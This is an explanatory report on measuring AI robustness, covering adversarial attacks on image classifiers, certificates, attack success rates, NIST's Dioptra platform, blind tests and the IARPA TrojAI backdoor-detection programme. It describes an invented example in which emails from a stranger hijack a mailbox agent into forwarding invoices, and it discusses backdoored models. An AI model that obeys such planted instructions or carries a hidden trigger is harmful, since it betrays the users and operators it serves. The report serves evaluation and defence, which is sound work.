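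More steps don't help a gradient attack if the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. A developer can cause this, sometimes by accident, by building a model whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, which Kurakin and colleagues call gradient masking. The model's boundaries between labels have barely moved, and an attacker can often still defeat it with images made for a substitute model. The upper bound on robustness from a gradient attack may therefore be far above the true figure.

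Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, instead of working within a fixed ε. An evaluator who records those sizes can plot an upper bound for every value of ε at once. For example, if the smallest change found for an image of a stop sign is 0.04, the classifier fails on that image at ε = 0.04 and at every larger ε.

### How a certificate works

One way to certify an image is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If a pixel has the value 0.50 and ε is 0.01, an attacker can set it anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. The evaluator gives every pixel such a range, calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could then take, and repeats this for each later layer. Suppose the final score for "stop" must lie between 4.1 and 6.0, and no other label can score above 3.8. Then no attack within ε can change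 the label from "stop", and the image is certified.

If another label could reach 4.5, the method gives no certificate. The image may still be robust, because there may be no single change that both lowers "stop" to 4.1 and raises the other label to 4.5. The gap between the calculated ranges and the scores a real change can produce tends to widen with every layer, which makes simple range calculations weak on large networks.

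Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The evaluator adds random noise to an image thousands of times and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ (sigma) and the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R can then alter the winning label:

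> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which any statistics package can calculate. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64. R measures the combined size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so in an image of 10,000 pixels it would allow every pixel to shift by only 0.0064. The proof covers only the classifier with the added noise, which is usually less accurate on clean images. Because the evaluator estimates p from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

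Certificates are the only evidence here that a better attack can't overturn, but they apply only to input changes within a stated limit, ε. They also work much better for images than for text. A stranger can write anything in a message to an email agent, and nobody has a convincing ε for that.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a road sign classifier on 1,000 images at a single value of ε.

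| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 950 correct | Ordinary accuracy is 95% |
| Weak attack (one gradient step) | 620 still correct | Robust accuracy is at most 62% |
| Strong attack (many steps, several starts) | 410 still correct | Robust accuracy is at most 41% |
| Certificate | 300 certified and correct | Robust accuracy is at least 30% |

True robust accuracy on these images lies between 30% and 41%, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the classifier is robust on the 110 images that survived the strong attack but have no certificate. The fall from 62% to 41% reflects a better attack on the same classifier. The table also allows a check for mistakes, since all 300 certified images should be among the 410 survivors. If the attack had fooled the classifier on even one certified image, the proof or the software would probably contain an error.

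The bus company cares about other signs too. If the 1,000 images are a random sample of the signs its buses pass, the 41% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points:

> 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.03

The margin on the lower figure is slightly smaller, so robust accuracy across all those signs plausibly lies between about 27% and 44%. Testing 100,000 images would shrink the margins to about a third of a point, but only a stronger attack or a better proof could narrow the gap between 30% and 41%.

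An evaluator who uses several attacks also has to combine their results image by image. Suppose that two attacks each fool the classifier on 200 of the 950 images, and that no image fools it under both. The classifier gets 750 right under either attack, so its average score is 75%. But a real attacker could choose the attack that works on each sign, leaving only 550 classified correctly, or 55%. Robust accuracy is the second figure. In the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe, the organisers ran every team's attack against every team's defence and scored each defence by the number of images it classified correctly. That was a sensible way to rank defences, but adding up results over all attacks gives a higher score than the worst case whenever different attacks succeed on different images.

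### Attempts to standardise the method

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, sorts assessment methods into three families. *Statistical* methods measure the network's performance on a dataset with a stated level of confidence, for example by testing the sign classifier on 2,000 photographs taken in fog. *Formal* methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, as a certificate does. *Empirical* methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. For example, the bus company might drive past real signs at dusk and have engineers review the classifier's mistakes.

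The second part, a 2023 standard, deals with formal methods. It explains how to state a property, such as the label staying the same across a range of inputs, and how to choose a technique for proving it. ISO and IEC have also worked on a third part, about statistical methods.

The series gives buyers and laboratories a useful common vocabulary, but it doesn't specify an ε, an attack or a pass mark for a road sign classifier, so two laboratories could follow it carefully and still get the 62% and the 41%. A search for the worst permitted change is also hard to place in the three families, because the evaluator reports a statistic without having sampled the changes at random.

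In 2020, the academic researchers Croce and Hein went further and standardised the attack. They released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that an evaluator can run without adjusting any settings. Two are iterated gradient attacks that choose their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that fools the model. The fourth alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so gradient masking can't stop it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of the original researchers had presumably tested their defences in good faith, but with attacks that were too weak.

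RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same period, ranks image classifiers by their results under AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. By 2024 the best entries classified roughly three-quarters of the photographs correctly under attack. The organisers restrict defences that AutoAttack handles badly, such as those that behave randomly, and they lower an entry's score when somebody finds a stronger attack against it.

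AutoAttack is still a good first check on an image classifier, and a vendor that hasn't run it or something stronger should have to explain why. No attack on language models has the same standing. HarmBench, a 2024 project, standardised a list of harmful requests and a way to grade the answers, but let researchers use their own attacks.

### Attack success rate

Evaluators of language models and agents usually report an attack success rate:

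> attack success rate = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ attacks counted

The evaluator has to define both parts of the fraction. In the mailbox case, the evaluator could count a success when the agent forwards an invoice, when it tries to and a filter blocks the email, or when it merely agrees to the stranger's request. The choice of denominator can change the result even more. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that an evaluator sets the agent 50 tasks and tries to hijack it 20 times during each one, for a total of 1,000 attempts. The agent forwards the invoices 50 times, across 15 of the tasks. The success rate is 5% if the evaluator divides by attempts, but 30% if it divides the number of tasks with at least one success by the total number of tasks.

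| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Attempts in which the agent opened the stranger's email | 50 ÷ 800 | 6.25% |
| All tasks, with any successful attempt counting as a success | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |
| Only tasks the agent can complete when nobody attacks it | 15 ÷ 40 | 37.5% |

All four rates describe the same test. The last one assumes that the 15 tasks are among the 40 that the agent can do. It is useful because an agent that can't send an email will never forward an invoice, so it can look robust simply because it lacks the ability. The same problem arises with images. In the road sign example, the strong attack succeeded on 540 of the 950 images that the classifier had got right, or 57%, but the classifier was wrong on 590 of the 1,000 images overall, or 59%.

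### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who can send one email can usually send many. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case, at least one attempt succeeds:

> chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

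With p = 1% and k = 25, the chance is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. After 69 attempts it passes 50%, and after 500 it exceeds 99%. An attack success rate of 1% per attempt therefore offers little comfort if attempts cost nothing and one success does all the damage. (CAISI also used 25 attempts in a hijacking test that comes up later.)

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be far off when they aren't. In the mailbox example, 5% of attempts succeeded, so 20 independent attempts should have succeeded at least once in about 64% of tasks. They did so in only 30%, because attacks succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and never on most. If an agent always failed on one task in 100 and never on the rest, the average success rate per attempt would be 1%, but 25 attempts per task would still succeed on only 1% of tasks. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker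 who studies each failed attempt and rewrites the email can do much better than it predicts. Evaluators should therefore repeat the attempts and count the result instead of calculating it from a single try.

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 3%, because a model with p = 3% would still produce 100 failures about 5% of the time. At p = 3%, an attacker with 25 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

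### NIST's guidance on statistics

AI 800-2, the NIST draft on which the international network built its guidance, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of the draft, presents it as voluntary guidance for the technical staff who run such tests. The draft is mainly about capability, but according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST acknowledges in the draft that many of its practices also suit other properties, including robustness. The draft's glossary defines robustness as keeping up performance "under a variety of circumstances". That would include conditions that are not attacks, such as fog, so an evaluator who reports robustness should say whether the test included attacks.

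Several of the draft's practices, as Princeton's researchers describe them, would have prevented the confusions above. Evaluators should document a test's settings, including the number of trials per question, limit their claims to what the test supports, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total. The draft also suggests releasing transcripts, as an emerging practice. With results for each task, a reader could recalculate all but one of the mailbox agent's four rates, and transcripts would show how often the agent had opened the stranger's email.

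Princeton's researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran 14 models more than 500 times in total, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Their study covers rephrased instructions and software faults, not attacks, but repetition is even more important in testing against attacks because an attacker can keep trying.

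NIST published a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, in February 2026. The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST wants evaluators to state which one they are estimating, give its uncertainty, and disclose the statistical model and assumptions behind the estimate.

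The two quantities need different margins of error. Suppose a test has n questions and m trials of each. In a simple case, the variance of a model's average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is:

> variance = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m)

B measures how much the model's true success rate varies between questions, and W measures how inconsistent the model is on repeats of the same question. More trials reduce only the part of the variance that comes from W, so an evaluator can't make up for having few questions by repeating them. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator can drop B ÷ n because the questions are fixed.

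In an example from NIST, the tested models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. NIST separated these two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical technique that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the technique often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions.

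The 1,000 attempts on the mailbox agent came from only 50 tasks, and the successes came from 15 of them. Treating the attempts as independent would give the 5% rate a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Calculating a rate for each task and measuring how much those rates vary gives a margin of at least 2.2 points for similar tasks.

When the true success rate of attacks is low, grading errors can distort the measured rate more than sampling error does. If 1% of attacks succeed and an automated grader wrongly marks 1% of the others as successes, the measured rate will be about 2%, and about half of the reported successes will be false. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a sample check. For attacks, evaluators could go further and read every transcript that the grader marked as a success, which is feasible when there are only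 a few dozen.

None of these margins accounts for attacks that the evaluator didn't try. NIST treats questions as a sample from a population, which is reasonable for exam questions, but an attacker picks whichever email works best. So a careful evaluator of the mailbox agent would report that a stranger who controlled one email succeeded in 5% of 1,000 attempts and at least once in 15 of 50 tasks. The evaluator would also give the margin of error, explain how they wrote the emails and how long that took, and say that the 5% applies only to those emails.

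## Dioptra, the test platform built by NIST

Dioptra is free software for testing machine learning models and recording the tests. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where the agency works with companies on practical security problems, built it to make large sets of tests manageable.

These sets grow quickly. Suppose the bus company wants to compare 4 classifier designs on 3 collections of road sign photographs, with 6 attacks at 5 strengths and 4 defences (one of which can be no defence at all):

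> 4 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 1,440 runs

At ten minutes a run, one computer would need ten days. Repeating every run with five different random seeds would take 50 days. The company would also need 48 runs without an attack, to measure ordinary accuracy, and it would have to train all the classifiers first.

Few evaluators need every combination. NIST recommends starting with assumptions about the threat and how the system will be used, then choosing the relevant attacks, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). If the bus company's attackers can reach the signs but not the camera's image files, perhaps only two of the six attacks are realistic, which leaves 480 runs. NIST also asks whether the product needs machine learning at all, which testing in Dioptra cannot determine.

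### One experiment from start to finish

NIST's tutorials teach Dioptra through harmless tasks. In *Running Hello World*, the user writes a function that prints a greeting, and later tutorials cover drawing random numbers, saving them and plotting them. *Workflow Architecture* outlines an experiment that includes attacks on a model but gives no results. The example below therefore uses Dioptra's procedure with invented names and figures.

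Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether adversarial training makes a road sign classifier more robust to an evasion attack. They first write each operation as a function in Python, the only language Dioptra runs. One function trains a classifier, another attacks a set of images, a third collects the classifier's predictions, and a fourth scores them. In Dioptra, a registered function is called a task, and a collection of files containing tasks is called a plugin. The evaluator can import existing Python packages, so they don't have to write the attack from scratch.

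Every task has typed inputs and outputs. The attack task, for example, takes a classifier, a set of images, a number for ε and a number of gradient steps, and returns a new set of images. Dioptra can detect these types automatically if the programmer has declared them in the code.

The evaluator then connects the tasks in an entrypoint, which is a reusable workflow. The main part of an entrypoint is the task graph, a list of steps in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data:

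```yaml
random_seed:
  configure_rng:
    seed: $seed
attacked_images:
  gradient_attack:
    model: $classifier
    dataset: $test_signs
    epsilon: $epsilon
    steps: $steps
  dependencies: [random_seed]
predictions:
  predict:
    model: $classifier
    dataset: $attacked_images
results:
  score:
    predictions: $predictions
    labels_from: $test_signs
```

Each block starts with the name of the step, followed by the task it runs and the inputs to that task. A dollar sign marks a value that comes from outside the block. The evaluator chooses `$epsilon` for each run, and `$attacked_images` is the output of an earlier step.

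Dioptra works out the order of the steps from these references. The example in NIST's *Task Graph* lists the prediction step above the step that produces the model it uses. Setting the random seed produces no output for the attack to use, however, so the evaluator has to declare that the attack depends on that step. The graph can't contain loops, so an attack with 40 gradient steps has to repeat them inside a single task.

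Before running anything, Dioptra checks that each task's inputs have the types it expects. NIST's *Entrypoints* gives the example of text supplied to a task that expects a table of data. The check catches many careless mistakes, but not the most dangerous ones for a robustness test. For example, an attack function might expect pixel values between 0 and 1 when the photographs use a scale from 0 to 255. Both are arrays of numbers, so the check could pass, but an ε of 0.03 would be far too small to matter, and the classifier would look very robust even if it weren't.

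To run the workflow, the evaluator attaches the entrypoint to an experiment, which groups related runs, and submits a job with parameter values. The job waits in a queue until a worker picks it up. A worker is a packaged environment containing the software the job needs, such as the machine learning library PyTorch. Dioptra comes with workers for ordinary processors, and users with graphics processors can add faster ones. If the queue's name doesn't exactly match the one in the worker's settings, the job may stay in the queue indefinitely.

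The evaluator can submit jobs through a web page or a Python script, but only the script is practical for 1,440 runs. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, Dioptra can run on a laptop or across several machines, although a laptop severely limits the available computing power.

Jobs can save their outputs as files called artifacts, which later jobs can load. Here, one training job saves an ordinary classifier and another saves a classifier with adversarial training. The evaluator then runs the same entrypoint on each of them, with ε at 0 for ordinary accuracy and at the chosen limit for the attack. They also run one extra test from a second entrypoint, which loads images that an earlier job attacked and saved. The results, on 1,000 photographs, might look like this:

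| Job | Classifier | Attack | Signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | None | 950 |
| 2 | Ordinary | One gradient step | 620 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 40 gradient steps | 410 |
| 4 | Adversarially trained | None | 910 |
| 5 | Adversarially trained | Images saved from job 3 | 850 |
| 6 | Adversarially trained | 40 gradient steps, calculated for this classifier | 560 |

The fair comparison is between jobs 3 and 6. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the 40-step attack from 41% to 56% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 percentage points. The 41% and 56% figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

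Job 5 would give a much more flattering result, 85%, because the attack in job 3 targeted a different classifier. This mistake is easy to make in software that encourages people to save and reuse data. DeepSec, an earlier platform for testing robustness, made it by testing defences on images that its attacks had made for undefended models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) repeats this criticism and two others: DeepSec contained some incorrect code, and it averaged a defence's results over attacks. A shared platform can spread an error to everyone who uses it, so its users need to check the attacks as carefully as the models.

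Dioptra stores numerical results as metrics, each tied to one step of one job. These metrics are convenient for plotting accuracy during training, but combining the six attacks image by image requires the classifier's prediction for every image in every job. The evaluator should save those predictions as artifacts from the start.

### What the snapshots preserve

Dioptra keeps a snapshot, or fixed version, of each plugin, entrypoint, artifact and other component. If the evaluator improves the attack function on Tuesday, the record of Monday's job still refers to Monday's version. Somebody else with access to the deployment can rerun the job with the same parameters and random seed to check the result. An evaluator using a folder of scripts could keep equally good records by hand, but would probably lose track of some of the 1,440 runs.

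Tests run in Dioptra are not always exactly repeatable. Some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run, even with a fixed seed. Tests of a model hosted by another company are harder still to repeat. A Python task could send prompts to the model, and Dioptra would preserve the code, but the company might replace the model the next day.

If the attack function contains a bug, a second laboratory that runs the same snapshot will get the same wrong answer. To check the robustness claim, and not just whether the result can be reproduced, the second laboratory should write or choose its own attack for the same threat model.

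### From a security testbed to version 1.1

Dioptra began as a security project. In *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, which NIST dates to June 2021, Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues described a modular platform in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. In July 2022, the NCCoE showed the first version to a federal advisory board on information security. *Measuring the Difference*, a session at the RSAC conference the same year, used the testbed to measure defences for hypothetical companies.

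A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development started in 2022 and that the software remained an alpha, or early test version, until 26 July 2024, as SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported. Version 1.0.0 added the web interface, user accounts and the tracking of every element of an experiment. NIST released it on the 270th day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the agency to help with model testing. (NIST's own data record gives 5 July as the date of the initial release, three weeks before the public announcement.)

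By then NIST was presenting Dioptra as a tool for much more than testing attacks. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the 2024 data record, describes software for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, which includes being reliable, fair, explainable and protective of privacy. The record lists 15 authors, 11 of them from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The wider aim is reasonable given the platform's design, since Dioptra can run a fairness measurement as readily as an attack if somebody writes the function. But Dioptra began with image classification, and SC Media mentioned speech recognition only as a use that users could adapt it for.

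In May 2026, NIST's page for *Dioptra* listed version 1.1.0 as the current release. The software's stated purpose had changed slightly, from assessing and tracking "identified AI risks" in 2024 to tracking potential benefits as well as negative consequences. Access controls were still listed as "coming soon", as they had been almost two years earlier.

### Developers, buyers, auditors and red teams

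NIST divides the people who might test a model into three parties. Developers, the first party, could rerun the same attacks after each round of training to see whether a change had weakened the model. Buyers, the second party, could test competing products before choosing one. Auditors, the third party, could repeat a vendor's tests instead of relying on the vendor's summary. NIST also expects researchers to use Dioptra, competition organisers to give it to participants as a common platform, and red teams to attack models inside it under controlled conditions.

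Developers are in the best position to do this because they have the model, the data and the programmers, all of which the bus company lacks. Nextgov reported in 2022 that NIST thought even consumers might eventually use the testbed to check how someone had assessed a product. SC Media noted that the documentation and demonstrations could help people with little programming experience, but NIST's view looks optimistic because even the greeting tutorial has the user paste in Python code and a task graph.

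The missing access controls matter most to buyers, auditors and red teams. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, users belong to groups with rules about who can use what, but so far the only group is "public". Two competing vendors would therefore be unwise to upload their classifiers to the same installation. An auditor can install a separate copy for each client, but this takes some extra work and loses much of the convenience of sharing.

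### The Measure function

NIST links Dioptra to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities. *Map* covers the setting where it will use a system and the risks that arise there. *Measure* covers the analysis and tracking of those risks, and *Manage* covers what the organisation does about them.

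In the Measure function, organisations choose suitable methods and metrics, evaluate the system for trustworthy characteristics, track risks over time and check whether their measurements work. One item is to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. The bus company could identify stickers on signs as a risk under Map, run the sticker tests in Dioptra under Measure, and decide under Manage whether to buy the classifier, demand a better one or keep the driver responsible for reading signs.

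Dioptra helps with the parts of Measure that a computer can carry out and record. It can't choose the risks or gather drivers' complaints about warnings that came too late. The framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a bus company that follows it still has to choose its own minimum score.

### No required attacks, pass mark or certificate

NIST doesn't require Dioptra's users to run a particular set of attacks, set a score that a model must reach, or issue a certificate to people who have used the software. As with the ISO/IEC series, two laboratories could use Dioptra correctly and still report different scores for the same classifier, such as 62% and 41%.

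A buyer therefore learns little from the words "tested with Dioptra", which only name the tool used. But a vendor that used Dioptra should be able to produce the task graph and parameters of every job easily, including the jobs that went badly, and a buyer could reasonably ask for them.

This freedom makes sense in a research tool, since any list of attacks from 2021 would be out of date by now. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used 15 attacks in its tests. Each of the main public software libraries of the time included fewer than 10 of them, so the researchers built their own platform. Software libraries tend to lag behind published attacks, and official lists would probably lag further.

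NIST could still offer a minimum test and leave vendors free to add stronger ones. For image classifiers, for example, it could publish an entrypoint that runs AutoAttack at stated values of ε and saves the model's answer for each image, and update it on a known schedule. Different laboratories could then compare at least one figure.

### Signs of use

There is little public evidence that anyone outside NIST relies on Dioptra. The clearest sign of practical use comes from NIST's own slides for a July webinar on protecting genetic data, where a timeline of the agency's work lists "testing with genomic models" beside Dioptra's name (NIST, 2026). The timeline also includes threat modelling for genomic sequencing, so the tests may be about attacks, but it doesn't show which models NIST tested or how they performed.

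Most other mentions of Dioptra are recommendations. In January, NIST (2026) included links to Dioptra in its slides for a workshop on cybersecurity and AI. On *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the NCCoE's projects, NIST promises practical guidance that will use "a test platform like Dioptra". Dioptra also has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but that doesn't show that anyone has used the tool.

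Some use of Dioptra probably goes unreported, because anyone can download it without telling NIST, and a company that finds a weakness in its own model has good reasons not to disclose it. NIST told SC Media in 2024 that feedback from users had helped shape the software. But Dioptra is meant for buyers and auditors, and five years after its first documentation, there should be some published purchasing decisions or audits that used it. Without them, Dioptra is easier to defend as a research project that helps NIST learn how to organise tests than as a service to the market.

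### Other public test software

Several other public bodies have paid for test software, and most of it does a narrower job than Dioptra.

| Software | Public backer | What it mainly tests | Where the tests come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | NIST | Models that Python code can run, at first image classifiers | Plugins that users write or import |
| Armory | US defence research agency DARPA | Image classifiers and other predictive models | Its own library and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
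| HEART | US defence department | Image classifiers and object detectors | Methods based on IBM's toolbox |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Language models and agents | Public benchmarks and tests that users write |
| AI Verify toolkit | Singapore | Conventional predictive models | Built-in technical tests and questions about the developer's processes |
| Moonshot | Singapore, through the AI Verify Foundation | Language models and applications built on them | Public benchmarks and red-teaming tools |

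Armory comes out of a DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. According to SoS-VO's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses*, one of the programme's aims was to create a testbed for finding out how well defences work and where they apply. Two Six Labs, which develops Armory, explains in *Getting Started* that users normally bring a model and a dataset and take the attack from Armory's library or from IBM's. Someone testing a single image classifier would probably get a first result sooner with Armory than with Dioptra.

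HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, written for military testers, follows Amelia, a fictional test engineer, as she examines a drone's object detector. She defends it with JPEG compression, which can blur away small changes to pixels, and then attacks it again with a conspicuous patch that compression is less likely to remove. This teaches more than a single score would, because she chooses the second attack with the defence in mind. However, the patch belongs to a different threat model, so its success wouldn't show that compression fails against small pixel changes.

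HEART's *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the gold standard. It also covers defensive distillation, which researchers broke about a decade ago, so a defence's inclusion in a government-funded library should not be taken as a recommendation. The section on certified defences is marked as still to be written.

Armory and HEART are less independent of each other than they look, because both depend on the IBM toolbox and an error in one of its attacks could affect the results from both. *AVISE* (2026), which introduces another framework for testing the security of AI systems, credits the toolbox with a modular design but argues that it relies too heavily on researchers to add new methods, and that learning how to do so is hard. Dioptra has much the same weakness, since its usefulness also depends on people contributing good plugins. Dioptra users can also import IBM's toolbox,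 which saves effort but brings in any errors it contains.

The Singaporean tools come closest to what a buyer without specialists might want. The AI Verify toolkit combines technical tests of robustness, fairness and explainability with a checklist about how the developer works. It produces a report but, like Dioptra, sets no pass mark. Some of its robustness tests alter images with effects such as blur and fog, so they measure resistance to natural disturbance rather than to an attacker.

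Inspect suits the mailbox agent better than Dioptra does. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. The evaluator can run the agent in a sealed environment with a fake mailbox, but still has to write the malicious emails and define what counts as a successful attack.

Inspect also makes repeated runs easier. *AVISE* cites earlier research that found most security tests for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Inspect has a setting that repeats every task and combines the scores. In Dioptra, the evaluator can do the same by submitting a job for each repeat and writing a task to combine the saved answers.

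## Blind tests on data the developer never sees

Anyone can download Dioptra or Inspect, so a model's developer can run the same attacks in private, adjust the model until it scores well, and only then invite a buyer to check. In a blind test, the evaluator keeps the test items, runs the model on them and returns the scores. Evaluators call these withheld items sequestered data.

A blind test guards against two faults. One is leakage, where test items end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers of language models collect so much text that they may pick up a published test or the material behind it. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems that the company drew from 117 papers and patents. OpenAI concedes that its models may already have seen those sources, according to Infobae's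 *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026).

Suppose a road sign classifier withstands a set of attacks on 80% of new photographs, but on every photograph from its training data. If a share c of the test photographs has leaked:

> measured score = (1 − c) × 80% + c × 100%

With a fifth of the photographs leaked, the score is 84%, and a buyer can't tell it from an honest 84%.

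The other fault is that a developer who knows the test can tune the classifier to the attacks in it and neglect the rest. Even when the photographs are secret, a developer who can keep submitting new versions can do some tuning. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of the classifier, all of which would truly withstand 80% of attacks. On 1,000 hidden photographs, chance typically moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of the 20 will score a little over 82% on average, and the developer will advertise that one. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions or keep a second hidden set for a final check.

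Because the data is secret, outsiders can't check a blind test. A bus company with the right files can rerun a Dioptra job and look for mistakes. If the evaluator in a blind test has mislabelled 50 photographs, or chosen attacks that happen to suit one vendor, nobody outside will notice. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the method, the scoring software and a sample of similar items, but buyers still have to trust whoever holds the secret data.

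### Software that detects faked faces

NIST's face recognition tests mostly measure accuracy, but in 2023 the agency used the same blind method to test defences against attack. A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a camera with something physical, such as a mask or a photograph of another person. Presentation attack detection software tries to spot this. Some attackers attempt impersonation, which means passing as a particular person, perhaps to get into a bank account. Others attempt evasion, which here means only avoiding recognition, for example to enter a casino despite a ban. NIST's catalogue of attacks uses "evasion" more broadly. Mei Ngan, who worked on the test, told NIST that it concerned defects that "some developers claim their software can detect".

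*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. Each developer could submit at most two, which left little room for tuning by trial and error. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories and about 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still images.

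The software can miss an attack or raise a false alarm about a genuine face. An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines both errors. Making the software stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms, so either rate means little without the other. NIST fixed the false alarm rate and reported the miss rate. The table shows the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved on several of the attack types when it could wrongly flag only 1% of genuine faces.

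| Attack type | Best miss rate, impersonation | Best miss rate, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame and the holder's hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the frame and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |

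The worst figure, 62%, is for the algorithm that did best against that attack. A different algorithm could catch 99% of Type 4 attacks in the evasion task, but only by also flagging 19% of genuine faces. Every algorithm did worse on the zoomed photographs, some by a lot, and an attacker could probably get much the same effect by holding the photograph closer to the camera.

Different algorithms had the best results in different rows of the table, so no single product did as well as the table as a whole suggests. The zeros are also less certain than they look. NIST had only 207 images of silicone masks, and an algorithm that misses 1.4% of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 207. The uncertainty is larger if many images show the same few masks. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm in every impersonation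 category, so this may be worth considering for a buyer who can afford several detectors.

NIST originally planned to disclose none of the nine attack types, partly to discourage tuning and partly because real attackers don't announce their methods. It then named the types that several developers could detect well and withheld the others, although public sources describe all nine. As a result, a border agency that reads about Type 4 can't tell its officers what to look for. But if NIST named it, attackers would learn which disguise worked best against the tested software. Withholding the name from a public report is defensible, provided NIST tells the agencies that need to know.

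The test covered only software that examines existing pictures. Ngan and colleagues left out special sensors, systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head, and injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the system a digital image. The error rates describe software from early 2023. Because the test used stored pictures, the people in them also couldn't see a score and try again with a better disguise.

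### Backdoored models in TrojAI

TrojAI was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020 and studied how an organisation that receives a trained model from an outside supplier can tell whether the model contains a backdoor, which IARPA calls a trojan. Research teams under contract wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and return the probability that it contains a trojan, and NIST ran the blind tests of these detectors.

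*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, states that the test teams trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks of a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, NIST released some of the models to the teams developing detectors and hid the rest in a test set and, in most rounds, a separate holdout set.

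Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file and uploaded it. NIST's computer ran the file in an isolated environment with no internet access, then posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours. NIST didn't send the hidden models to the teams because people might have solved the problem by hand, and the aim was an automatic detector. The isolation made work harder for the teams, because when research software breaks, its author often has to be there to fix it.

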